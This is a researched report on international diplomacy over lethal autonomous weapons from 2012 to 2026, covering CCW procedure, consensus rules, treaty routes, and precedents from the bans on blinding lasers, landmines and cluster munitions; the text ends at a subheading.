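# Autonomous weapons diplomacy, 2012–2026, and what it teaches advocates on frontier AI risk

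## Autonomous weapons and how weapons treaties are made

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN papers call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners prefer "killer robots". Armed forces have owned a few of them for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and in 2026 press reports linked civilian deaths in Ukraine to newer ones. Since 2012 a coalition of campaigners, scientists and governments has sought international rules on autonomous weapons. Most of the diplomacy takes place in Geneva, among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately.

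In November 2026 the CCW's parties again declined to start treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Shortly before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had voted for negotiations. The two results are compatible because the bodies have different members and decision rules, and their decisions carry different legal weight.

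### Autonomy is a function

Every attack goes through steps that militaries call the targeting cycle: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it with force and assessing the result. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) defines an autonomous weapon as one that completes this cycle without a human stepping in. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, belongs to a group that campaigns for regulation, but the US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also define these weapons by what they do. The ICRC calls selecting and engaging targets the "critical functions", and most of the debate is about those two.

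Uncrewed aircraft that can attack ground targets differ in whether a person picks the target and decides to fire. A remotely piloted drone may fly itself between waypoints by satellite navigation, which helps find the target, but a person at a control station still makes both decisions. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area until a target appears. Its operators send it to an area, where it searches for radar signals and attacks a matching radar without anyone approving that particular strike.

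Under this definition, autonomous weapons already exist, so a rule cannot simply forbid a future technology. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships, and the Patriot air-defence system can both fire without human input. Early in the Geneva talks, some governments tried to classify such defences as "automatic" to keep them out of the discussion.

The other consequence is that a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce. Engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside how much it depends on a human. The nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe relied on agreed rules for counting weapons. Missiles and tanks don't change type between inspections, but a software update could make a piloted drone autonomous overnight. Sauer concludes that states should accept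 a duty to keep meaningful human control instead of trying to list forbidden machines. Such control means that people retain enough understanding of and influence over a weapon to be responsible for each attack.

Diplomats have nonetheless needed to describe the weapons they are discussing. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, worked from a draft that its chair revised repeatedly. In the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a system counts as an autonomous weapon if it can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. It still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand or someone uses it only to damage objects.

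According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in September 2026 that the final wording depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt it, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition simply by describing an autonomous mode as secondary. The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group of targets that military personnel have picked out. On that reading, a munition that searches for any radar of a certain type falls within the definition, while a missile that officers fire at one formation they have identified may not. The definition remains provisional because the parties kept the right to change it.

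### A protocol to the CCW

According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the CCW is a framework of general provisions, and its prohibitions are in protocols, each a binding set of rules on one kind of weapon. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after wars. Any party may propose another at any time, and campaigners' obvious goal has been a sixth, on autonomous weapons.

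This route is attractive because of its membership. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Iran and North Korea are not parties. Each party chooses which protocols to accept, and 111 have joined the one on blinding lasers and 99 the one on explosive remnants. A government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore decline to join it.

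In practice, such a government can also stop the other parties from adopting a protocol that would not have bound it. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the parties make decisions only when no party objects. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blamed this rule for the lack of progress on either autonomous or incendiary weapons at the December 2021 conference.

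The consensus rule was never written down. Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, writing for the blog Disarmament Insight (2011), found the word "consensus" in neither the Convention's article on new protocols nor the rules of procedure. New protocols must be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and delegates adopted the Convention in 1980 without a vote. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, adds that they skipped the vote because they could not agree on how to hold one. She cites a 1995 opinion from the UN's legal office, which held that leaving the question undecided set no rule for later and that the conference may choose another procedure. She proposes keeping consensus as the aim and allowing a two-thirds vote when it fails. Caughley is more cautious. He thinks a new protocol does in effect require consensus, but that lesser decisions, such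 as which of two drafts to work from, should not.

Elvira Rosert, who wants to end the consensus rule, grants that it makes taking part attractive to reluctant states and that states comply more readily with norms they have agreed to. If a majority forced a vote, the outvoted states might also leave, and their participation is the main reason for using the CCW. So far the legal argument has had little effect on how the parties behave. In November 2024 Russia held up even the adoption of the rules of procedure, and Stop Killer Robots complained in *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) that delegates lost much of a day to the dispute.

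The parties also decide by consensus what diplomats may discuss before there is a treaty. They set the expert group's task, or mandate, at a Review Conference held roughly every five years and at smaller meetings in between. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. An instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the phrase.

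A negotiating mandate is much more specific, because it is a formal decision requiring diplomats to negotiate a text. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes one that seven states proposed in October 2026. It would have given an expert group three sessions in 2027, totaling twenty-five days, and required the group to deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Løvold expected the United States and Russia to press for voluntary measures, a veto at every stage and no firm deadline. Seemingly procedural disputes over a mandate can take up a whole conference because delegates are arguing over whether the result will be law, who can stop it and when it must be finished.

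### A resolution of the General Assembly

All UN member states sit in the General Assembly, including the sixty-odd that have not joined the CCW, and no state has a veto there. Disarmament resolutions need only a majority to pass. They go first to the First Committee, where every state has a vote, and then to the full Assembly, which usually confirms the result some weeks later.

However, such a resolution does not bind anyone; it only makes requests. In resolution 78/64, for example, the UN General Assembly "calls upon" states to join the CCW, and dozens have stayed out. But a vote creates a public record of each government's choice, which helps campaigners show that a blocking state is isolated.

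The Assembly can also organise treaty negotiations or adopt a treaty itself. The CCW came out of a conference that the Assembly organised after governments had failed to agree on inhumane weapons in talks convened by the ICRC. In 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty banning nuclear tests, which had stalled in the Conference on Disarmament, another forum that decides by consensus. Russia went along but insisted that this set no precedent. The Assembly could do the same for autonomous weapons if enough members wished, although the treaty would apply only to states that chose to join.

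### A standalone treaty

Willing states can also negotiate outside the CCW. They did so for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008, in both cases after CCW members could not agree on a ban. Participants sought consensus but could vote if they did not reach it. By early 2021, according to Rosert, 164 states had joined the landmine treaty and 110 the cluster munitions treaty, compared with 109 for the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

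Opponents of a ban cannot block a standalone treaty, but it does not bind them either. Caughley noted in 2011 that many governments liked a weaker CCW text on cluster munitions because it might draw in large producers and users for whom the standalone treaty went too far. Rosert worries that governments will stop shifting their positions if supporters of a ban meet on their own. Drawing on research into the landmine ban, she argues that these shifts happen gradually, as governments hear the same arguments year after year.

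Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face the same choice. A CCW protocol could include the states with the most advanced programmes, but only on terms each of them accepts. A standalone treaty could be strict from the start but might not constrain those programmes.

### The people and governments involved

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, lobbies for a treaty. Human Rights Watch helped to found the coalition, and in 2012 it published the first report on autonomous weapons by a major campaigning group. Another founder was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scholars, including Sauer, that a roboticist, a physicist and two philosophers set up in 2009. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, organised open letters on autonomous weapons in 2015 and 2017 and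 later turned to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

Unlike these groups, the ICRC is recognised by governments as the guardian of the law of war, but it still takes sides. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027 and asked them to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

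Løvold reports that 130 governments have signalled support for a treaty, a figure from a monitoring project run by Stop Killer Robots. The October 2026 proposal came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Russia and the United States lead the resistance and argue that existing law is enough. At a September 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Other military powers' positions are less clear. China told the same meeting that it supported developing rules, provided the next mandate was agreed by consensus. Britain spoke warmly of progress and asked that it preserve the consensus already achieved.

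### What it means for a state to move

Campaigns often announce that governments are changing their positions. A government can change what it says, how it votes, whether it backs a treaty, whether it accepts a negotiating mandate, or which weapons it builds and uses. These changes differ greatly in how much a government gives up by making them and how easily it can reverse them.

Statements are the weakest sign of a state's commitment. In September 2026, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on the expert group's report, but in the same speech it stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Russia endorses human control over weapons but says each state should decide what form it takes. A vote is more public, but a resolution does not oblige its supporters to do anything. Sponsors can also win votes by softening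 the text, so a rising total may reflect a weaker resolution.

Backing a treaty commits a government to a general aim, though a country with no programme of its own gives up little by doing so. Accepting a negotiating mandate is a bigger commitment, because it begins a process leading to a text that the government must eventually sign or refuse. Support falls roughly as the commitment grows. Compared with the 163 votes and the 130 expressions of support, fewer states spoke up for a binding instrument at the November 2026 conference. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 midway through it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had put the number ready to negotiate on the expert group's text at over 70, of which 66 were CCW parties. These counts cover different memberships and dates, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide.

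Changes in what states build and use matter most, because they are the purpose of the diplomacy. They are also the hardest to observe because, as Sauer explains, a weapon's autonomy is not visible from outside. A government may restrict its own weapons without a treaty, and a treaty may change nothing on the battlefield if the states that fight with these weapons do not join.

A government's stated position may change after a campaign for some other reason. The government may have already held the view and only then found an occasion to state it, seen a neighbour use the weapons, or concluded that its rivals would gain more from them than it would. Better evidence of influence would be an official's own account of why a position changed, or a difference between similar governments that campaigners did and did not reach. Sometimes a phrase can be traced to a campaign. The campaign group Article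 36 introduced "meaningful human control", and in 2021 Sauer reported that the general idea had spread to the United States and the ICRC. That is fair evidence of an effect on what governments say, but it does not show whether any of them built or used their weapons differently.

### Main dates, 2012–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Human Rights Watch publishes its first report on autonomous weapons; the US Defense Department issues a directive on autonomy in weapons |
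| 2013 | Campaigners launch the coalition now named Stop Killer Robots |
| 2014 | CCW parties begin informal expert talks |
| July 2015 | FLI publishes an open letter from AI and robotics researchers |
| December 2016 | The Fifth Review Conference creates the Group of Governmental Experts |
| November 2019 | CCW parties adopt eleven guiding principles |
| December 2021 | The Sixth Review Conference ends without a negotiating mandate |
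| 2023 | CCW parties tell the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument |
| November 2024 | The First Committee adopts a resolution on autonomous weapons, draft L.77 |
| September 2026 | The expert group adopts its set of elements by consensus |
| November 2026 | The Seventh Review Conference ends without a mandate to negotiate a treaty |

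## Earlier campaigns: blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Stop Killer Robots took people and methods from earlier weapons campaigns. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) notes that several of its ten founding organisations had belonged to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and that two veterans of that campaign, Mary Wareham and Jody Williams, helped to lead the new one. In a memo to diplomats, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) presented the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for outlawing a weapon before armies use it. The treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) showed that willing governments could ban weapons outside the CCW. Rosert and Sauer (2020) argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the campaign followed these models too closely.

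### Blinding lasers

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and by the 1980s several were also developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments knew nothing about these weapons and thought they were science fiction. Sweden also raised the issue in the UN's First Committee in 1986 and 1987, but governments there showed as little interest.

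The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The experts first considered whether anyone would manufacture the weapons in quantity and whether they would really blind people. Next they studied the medical effects and compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries took part in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade deliberate blinding, but most favoured a new CCW protocol.

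The experts had almost no victims to study. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes one of the first known cases, an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who lost the sight of an eye after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. The evidence was mostly medical prediction that a laser would burn the retina, that no treatment could repair it, and that a person blinded suddenly in adulthood would probably suffer severe depression. But people could picture blindness even if they had never heard of the weapon. In 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

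A harder problem was that the expected victims were combatants. Doswald-Beck writes that officials readily accepted a duty to protect civilians, but that many struggled with the idea that the law should limit the harm one soldier may do to another in battle.

The forum was the CCW's first Review Conference, which governments had called to deal with landmines. Sweden pressed them to leave room for other subjects. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries spoke in favour of a laser protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. Since the conference was likely to require consensus, American opposition could have ended the effort.

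The American position changed within eight months. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair and listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses, while the US Army was preparing to buy a laser mounted on a rifle. According to Doswald-Beck, this news alarmed ministries that had thought the weapons were far off. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes. By the end of July, 51 members of Congress had written to Secretary of Defense William Perry to support a ban. After the Pentagon reviewed its policy, Perry announced on 1 September that it prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations.

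Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and the ICRC's contacts with prompting the review. She worked for the ICRC, so she had an interest in that account, but the order of events fits it. The Pentagon said in October that the United States had a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. The two explanations can both be true, because campaigners had been arguing that the lasers would be as cheap as rifles and would soon reach terrorists and repressive governments.

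The United States also had little to lose from a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cited estimates that the country had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one. People who worked on the programmes told the organisation that lasers would add little on a battlefield that already had accurate long-range weapons.

American support also shaped the text. The protocol adopted on 13 October 1995 took its central definition from Perry's statement, so it covers only lasers designed to blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges, and the negotiators replaced a general ban on blinding with a duty to take "all feasible precautions". Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four states objected that this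 would need verification. The negotiators dropped the idea but kept a ban on transfers.

Human Rights Watch had warned that Perry's wording would let every existing American programme continue. Yet that same October the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser, although it had signed a contract for the weapon the day before Perry's announcement and officials held that it fell outside the ban. The United States thus changed its weapons programme as well as its stated policy. Doswald-Beck also saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from sale.

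Two decades later, campaigners and sceptics drew opposite lessons from this success. Human Rights Watch conceded in *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, that autonomous weapons were a far broader and more revolutionary class than blinding lasers, but argued that this made an early ban more pressing. Crootof (2015), a law professor, replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the same difference makes states less willing to agree to one. She granted that no signatory had broken the laser ban, but argued that governments had known exactly what they were giving up and could still use lasers to aim, dazzle and even kill. She listed twelve traits that earlier studies had linked to successful bans, such as a weapon's ineffectiveness and a clear, narrow prohibition, and found that only one, an active civil society, favoured a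 ban on autonomous weapons. The two arguments are partly compatible, since a ban can be both urgent and unlikely.

### Landmines

Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on them or comes too close. For most of the twentieth century, armies regarded them as ordinary defensive weapons. Rosert and Sauer describe how campaigners changed that view. The ICRC and two human rights groups, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, published field hospital data showing how many people mines injured and how widespread the problem was. Photographs of people who had lost limbs made the figures concrete. Campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims, although Rosert and Sauer note that some data suggested otherwise.

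Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and by 1996 it had 600 member groups in more than 40 countries. Its supporters also attacked the military case for mines, citing studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Horowitz and Macdonald think this may be the most important reason for the campaign's success. By the 1990s newer weapons could do most of what mines did, so the major powers did not fight hard to keep them. The United States made an exception for the border between the two Koreas.

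Even so, the CCW could not agree to ban antipersonnel mines. The conference that adopted the laser protocol failed to finish its main task, tightening the CCW's existing rules on mines. Talks resumed in Geneva in 1996 and ended on 3 May with a text that had looser rules for "smart" mines than for older types. More than 40 states already wanted to prohibit all antipersonnel mines, but they could not win the consensus they needed.

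Canada then invited the governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. On 5 October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by asking every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby (1998), members of the ICRC's delegation at the final negotiations, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the appeal surprised the governments in the room. Only about fifty states publicly supported a ban at the time. Austria circulated a draft a few weeks later, and in December the UN General Assembly urged states to pursue a treaty, with 157 votes in favour, none against and ten abstentions. A similar number of states now vote for talks on autonomous weapons, but in 1996 Canada had already offered to host a signing and set a deadline for it before the vote.

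The organisers also restricted who could vote on the treaty. In June 1997, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 signed a declaration endorsing a ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring antipersonnel mines. Only governments that supported the declaration could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo that September, where a two-thirds majority could settle any point on which consensus failed. Everyone else could attend as an observer. A government hostile to a ban therefore could not veto the text, as it can in the CCW.

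China, India and Russia stayed away from the talks. The United States took part and asked for changes. The Acronym Institute, which monitored the talks, summed up the US demands as keeping mines in Korea, keeping mines packed with certain anti-tank weapons, and having the right to leave the treaty if attacked, or a long delay to the same effect. Some allies were willing to support parts of this list, but most delegations, especially those from mined countries, wanted no exceptions. They also rejected another state's proposal to allow mines temporarily "under exceptional circumstances for its national security".

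Disagreement over verification could also have delayed the treaty. Some governments wanted an elaborate inspection regime like those in disarmament agreements. The ICRC favoured as much verification as possible but urged states not to delay the prohibition over it, since most states had respected earlier bans on particular weapons that had no inspections.

The Oslo conference finished ahead of its three-week schedule. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's speech, more than 120 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, but the United States did not. Maslen and Herby attribute the success partly to political will and the skill of the South African chairman, Jakob Selebi. They also credit something no campaign could plan for, the press attention that followed the death of Princess Diana, a prominent supporter of the campaign, the day before the conference opened.

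### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and stay on the ground, where, according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), children, farmers and returning refugees often set them off. Campaigners called these unexploded submunitions "de facto landmines", which linked cluster munitions to the existing stigma against landmines. They also had recent evidence from southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired cluster munitions in the summer of 2006 and civilians were being hurt as they came home.

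That November, at the CCW's Third Review Conference, only 25 states backed a declaration calling for an agreement on cluster munitions, about half as many as had supported a landmine ban when Axworthy spoke. Norway invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007 without waiting for more backers. It led a process much like Canada's, with regional conferences to win support and the option of a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Delegates adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

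Armies valued cluster munitions for hitting troops and vehicles spread over a large area, and the treaty makes some allowance for this. It exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each one weighs more than four kilograms, detects and engages a single target, and destroys or disables itself if it fails. Negotiators in 2008 thus treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard for civilians, although campaigners on autonomous weapons soon tried to restrict that same ability.

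The United States, Russia and China did not join the cluster munitions ban. They preferred a weaker protocol in the CCW, but that protocol failed in November 2011 because governments that had accepted the full ban refused to endorse a lower standard. The CCW's consensus rule can therefore prevent states from weakening a strong norm as well as from adopting a new one.

### What a treaty achieves without the great powers

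In 1997, while the landmine treaty was still a draft, the ICRC answered the objection that great powers would not join. It pointed out that some states had taken decades to ratify the 1925 ban on poison gas, and that two major powers had voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Most states had still observed both rules. The argument is that a treaty makes a weapon disreputable, so even governments outside the treaty become reluctant to use it. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer, citing the political scientist Adam Bower, called the Mine Ban Treaty one of the most effective arms control agreements because it led non-members to comply and almost completely ended the use, production and trade of antipersonnel mines.

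The effect on members is easy to show. The Harvard clinic counts 94 member states that have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 that have finished clearing their land. The effect on non-members is harder to isolate. Horowitz and Macdonald reported that world stockpiles had fallen from about 100 million in the 1990s to about 50 million, but the mines that members destroyed could account for nearly all of that drop. Non-members have also refrained from blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch suggested that stigma may have contributed, but the weapons' low military value could also explain it.

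The war in Ukraine was a harder test for the treaties, because both sides had a use for the weapons. Russia, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, has used mines widely there. In November 2024 the United States decided to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member, and mine survivors protested the decision at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia later that month. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which covers the campaign's latest annual report, lists new mine use by Ukraine itself and by Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Russia and Ukraine have also used cluster munitions. Any restraint the treaties created among non-members has not held where commanders badly wanted the weapons.

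Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84% were civilians. Roughly half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty. Casualties rose in Syria after the Assad government fell and civilians returned to old battlefields, so the increase there is poor evidence of whether the norm is weakening now.

The withdrawals are more direct evidence. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five are on or near Russia's border and cited regional security. Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, a step that Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, called unlawful.

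Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty during the war, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the fighting ends. The delegates in Oslo had refused an American request for a right to withdraw if attacked. Their reasoning was sound, since a ban that lapses in wartime would protect few people. But the rule gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, and the five withdrawals are consistent with that incentive.

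Defenders of the treaty can reply that it still binds 162 states and that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, puts the area cleared in 2025 at 163 square kilometres. These are real benefits that do not depend on Russia. But membership totals are a weaker measure of restraint, because most members have no neighbour they would want to lay mines against. The five states that left were among those for which the promise had become hardest to keep.

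A government that leaves the Mine Ban Treaty after destroying its stockpile must buy or manufacture mines again, which takes time and which its neighbours can see. They would get no such warning if a software update made its piloted drones autonomous.

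## From campaign launch to deadlock in Geneva, 2012–2021

Human Rights Watch published its report on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and a year later the CCW's parties agreed to discuss them. In the five years before the report, the scholars who first raised the subject had received little response. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began calling for an international code of conduct in 2007. In 2010 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which he had helped to found the year before, met in Berlin and proposed a norm against deploying autonomous weapons. In early 2011 no established campaigning organisation had the subject on its agenda.

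### How the cause found sponsors

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had followed the issue since 2007, initially as an example of a cause campaigners ignored. She argues that a few well-connected organisations decide which weapons get attention. In humanitarian disarmament these are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Once one of them commits resources, smaller groups follow, and a cause that both neglect tends to stay marginal. Both had at first declined to take up autonomous weapons because the issue seemed too close to science fiction.

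Events after November 2012 fit Carpenter's theory. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, she counts nine well-known organisations on a steering committee within a month of the Human Rights Watch report. Thirty groups came to a conference in London before the campaign's public launch in April 2013, and 29 had formally joined by mid-May. On the day the report came out, Carpenter wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that it had also made the argument more focused. Earlier critics had variously claimed that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians, that they would make wars more likely, and that people have a right not to die by a machine's decision. Human Rights Watch concentrated on protecting civilians, which she thought was most likely to persuade military officers and specialists in the law of war.

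By contrast, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) interviewed campaigners for *Targeting Lethal Weapons* and found that much of the influence lay with a small group of professionals who move between organisations and know one another from earlier campaigns. Two of them, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, had worked on the cluster munitions ban and founded Article 36 in 2011. In March 2012 it became the first such organisation to call publicly for a ban on autonomous weapons. A planning memo on the subject had been circulating at Human Rights Watch since October 2011 "with no particular urgency", according to Mary Wareham, who later coordinated the campaign. Human Rights Watch began work on its report soon after Article 36's call, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen infer that it wanted a say in how the new campaign would define the problem. On 17 November 2012, two days before the report came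 out, seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form a coalition.

They also play down a September 2011 speech by the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, which Carpenter treats as a turning point. Kellenberger said that nobody had yet turned such systems into weapons, and he asked his audience to consider that such systems might cause fewer civilian casualties than existing weapons.

Their account better explains why Human Rights Watch acted when it did, while Carpenter's better explains why its decision mattered, since Article 36 had called for a ban eight months earlier without prompting a comparable rush to join. The evidence cannot fully separate an organisation's influence from that of its staff, because the same few people were the source of both.

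The choice of sponsor affected the campaign's demands. Sharkey's group had the technical knowledge to argue about degrees of autonomy and how to regulate them. Human Rights Watch and its partners knew how to campaign for bans on humanitarian grounds, so they demanded a pre-emptive ban. But as Laura Boillot of Article 36 said in 2017, campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had relied on the testimony of injured people, which was impossible for weapons nobody had used.

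### Talks without a stated goal, 2014–2020

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, submitted a report on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council. According to *The War on “Killer Robots”* (Fan, 2017), he recommended that governments suspend development nationally while a panel studied the consequences. That November the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014. This gave the subject a regular place on the diplomatic calendar but also put it under the CCW's consensus rule.

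Governments could agree so quickly because the talks committed them to nothing. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, notes that the mandate named no outcome beyond a deeper understanding of the weapons. Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and April 2016, and during this period an open letter from AI researchers brought the issue wide publicity. Fan reports that diplomats mostly discussed whether to have a ban, which made governments wary of proposing definitions. At the 2016 meeting, Russia wanted only discussion, and even governments that disliked the weapons would not press for a moratorium.

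The Fifth Review Conference in December 2016 replaced the informal meetings with the Group of Governmental Experts. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes the group's work in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that governments should review new weapons for legality. Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that thought existing law was enough could both accept all eleven.

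The group then lost more than a year to the pandemic. Hertwig (2022), in the German journal *Vereinte Nationen*, blames the standstill mainly on Russia, which blocked CCW work under pandemic conditions until April 2021. The group met for twenty days that year, more than in any previous year, ahead of the Sixth Review Conference in December.

With more time, delegates found out how far apart they were. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that the law of war requires judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement. Most delegations wanted to state that humans must keep "control" over these weapons, but Canada, Israel and the United States, among others, opposed the word.

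The ICRC proposed that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, and never people. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, none of which was leading the resistance to a treaty, argued that the proposal was legally unworkable.

### The case against a treaty

Russia set out the objectors' case most fully. In September 2021 it submitted a working paper, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, stating that the law of war applies to highly autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted". Russia argued that the duties to protect civilians, avoid unnecessary suffering and keep attacks proportionate already cover every weapon. It also argued that a new treaty would divide weapons into good and bad ones according to some governments' political preferences, and that hasty rules could hold back civilian robotics.

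India and the United States also argued that existing law was sufficient, and Israel thought it was enough to clarify that law and the duties under it. The United States was willing to write a new text if it was voluntary. Space War's *US proposes code of conduct at UN for killer robots* reports that the American official Josh Dorosin told the group on 2 December 2021 that "a non-binding code of conduct" was the best way forward.

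Human Rights Watch (2021) answered in a briefing paper for the Review Conference. Its legal argument begins with the duty to attack only combatants. Fighters often wear no uniform, and a uniformed soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, so the attacker has to judge behaviour and intentions. Proportionality requires the attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage at the moment of attack, and small changes in the facts can change the answer. Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could program a machine for every such case. It added that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions would have assumed that only people used force, so their rules leave open whether a person must make the decision.

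The argument about what machines cannot do is the weaker part of this reply. When Carpenter blogged about the 2012 report, a commenter who also opposed the weapons complained of "unsupported assertions about what machines can't do" and predicted that campaigners would get stuck in disputes over the limits of AI. The argument about what the law leaves open is stronger because it does not depend on the technology, and the dispute between Austria and the United States over human involvement supports it. Human Rights Watch observed that the protocol on blinding lasers had settled a similar disagreement, but a government that prefers to interpret the law for itself has little reason to want this one settled.

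#### Would autonomy spare civilians?

Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce accidental attacks on civilians. In its paper, it attributed part of the harm in war to operators' errors, their mental or physical state, and their "ethical, religious or moral values". The United States likewise told the group that accurate autonomous weapons could sometimes raise ethical standards.

Human Rights Watch took almost the opposite view of human feeling, regarding compassion as a restraint on killing that autonomous weapons would remove. It also quoted the philosopher Peter Asaro, a founder of Sharkey's group, who holds that respect for human dignity depends on how a decision to kill is made and who makes it, as well as on the result. If Asaro is right, greater accuracy cannot justify the weapons. Several Latin American governments and others added that algorithms trained on flawed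 data could repeat social prejudices when picking targets. Russia and the United States said it was too early to include that risk in the Geneva group's recommendations.

Even if autonomy spares civilians in some settings, that is a much stronger argument against a total ban than against the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Support for the two-tier approach grew during 2021.

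#### Can governments regulate what they have not defined?

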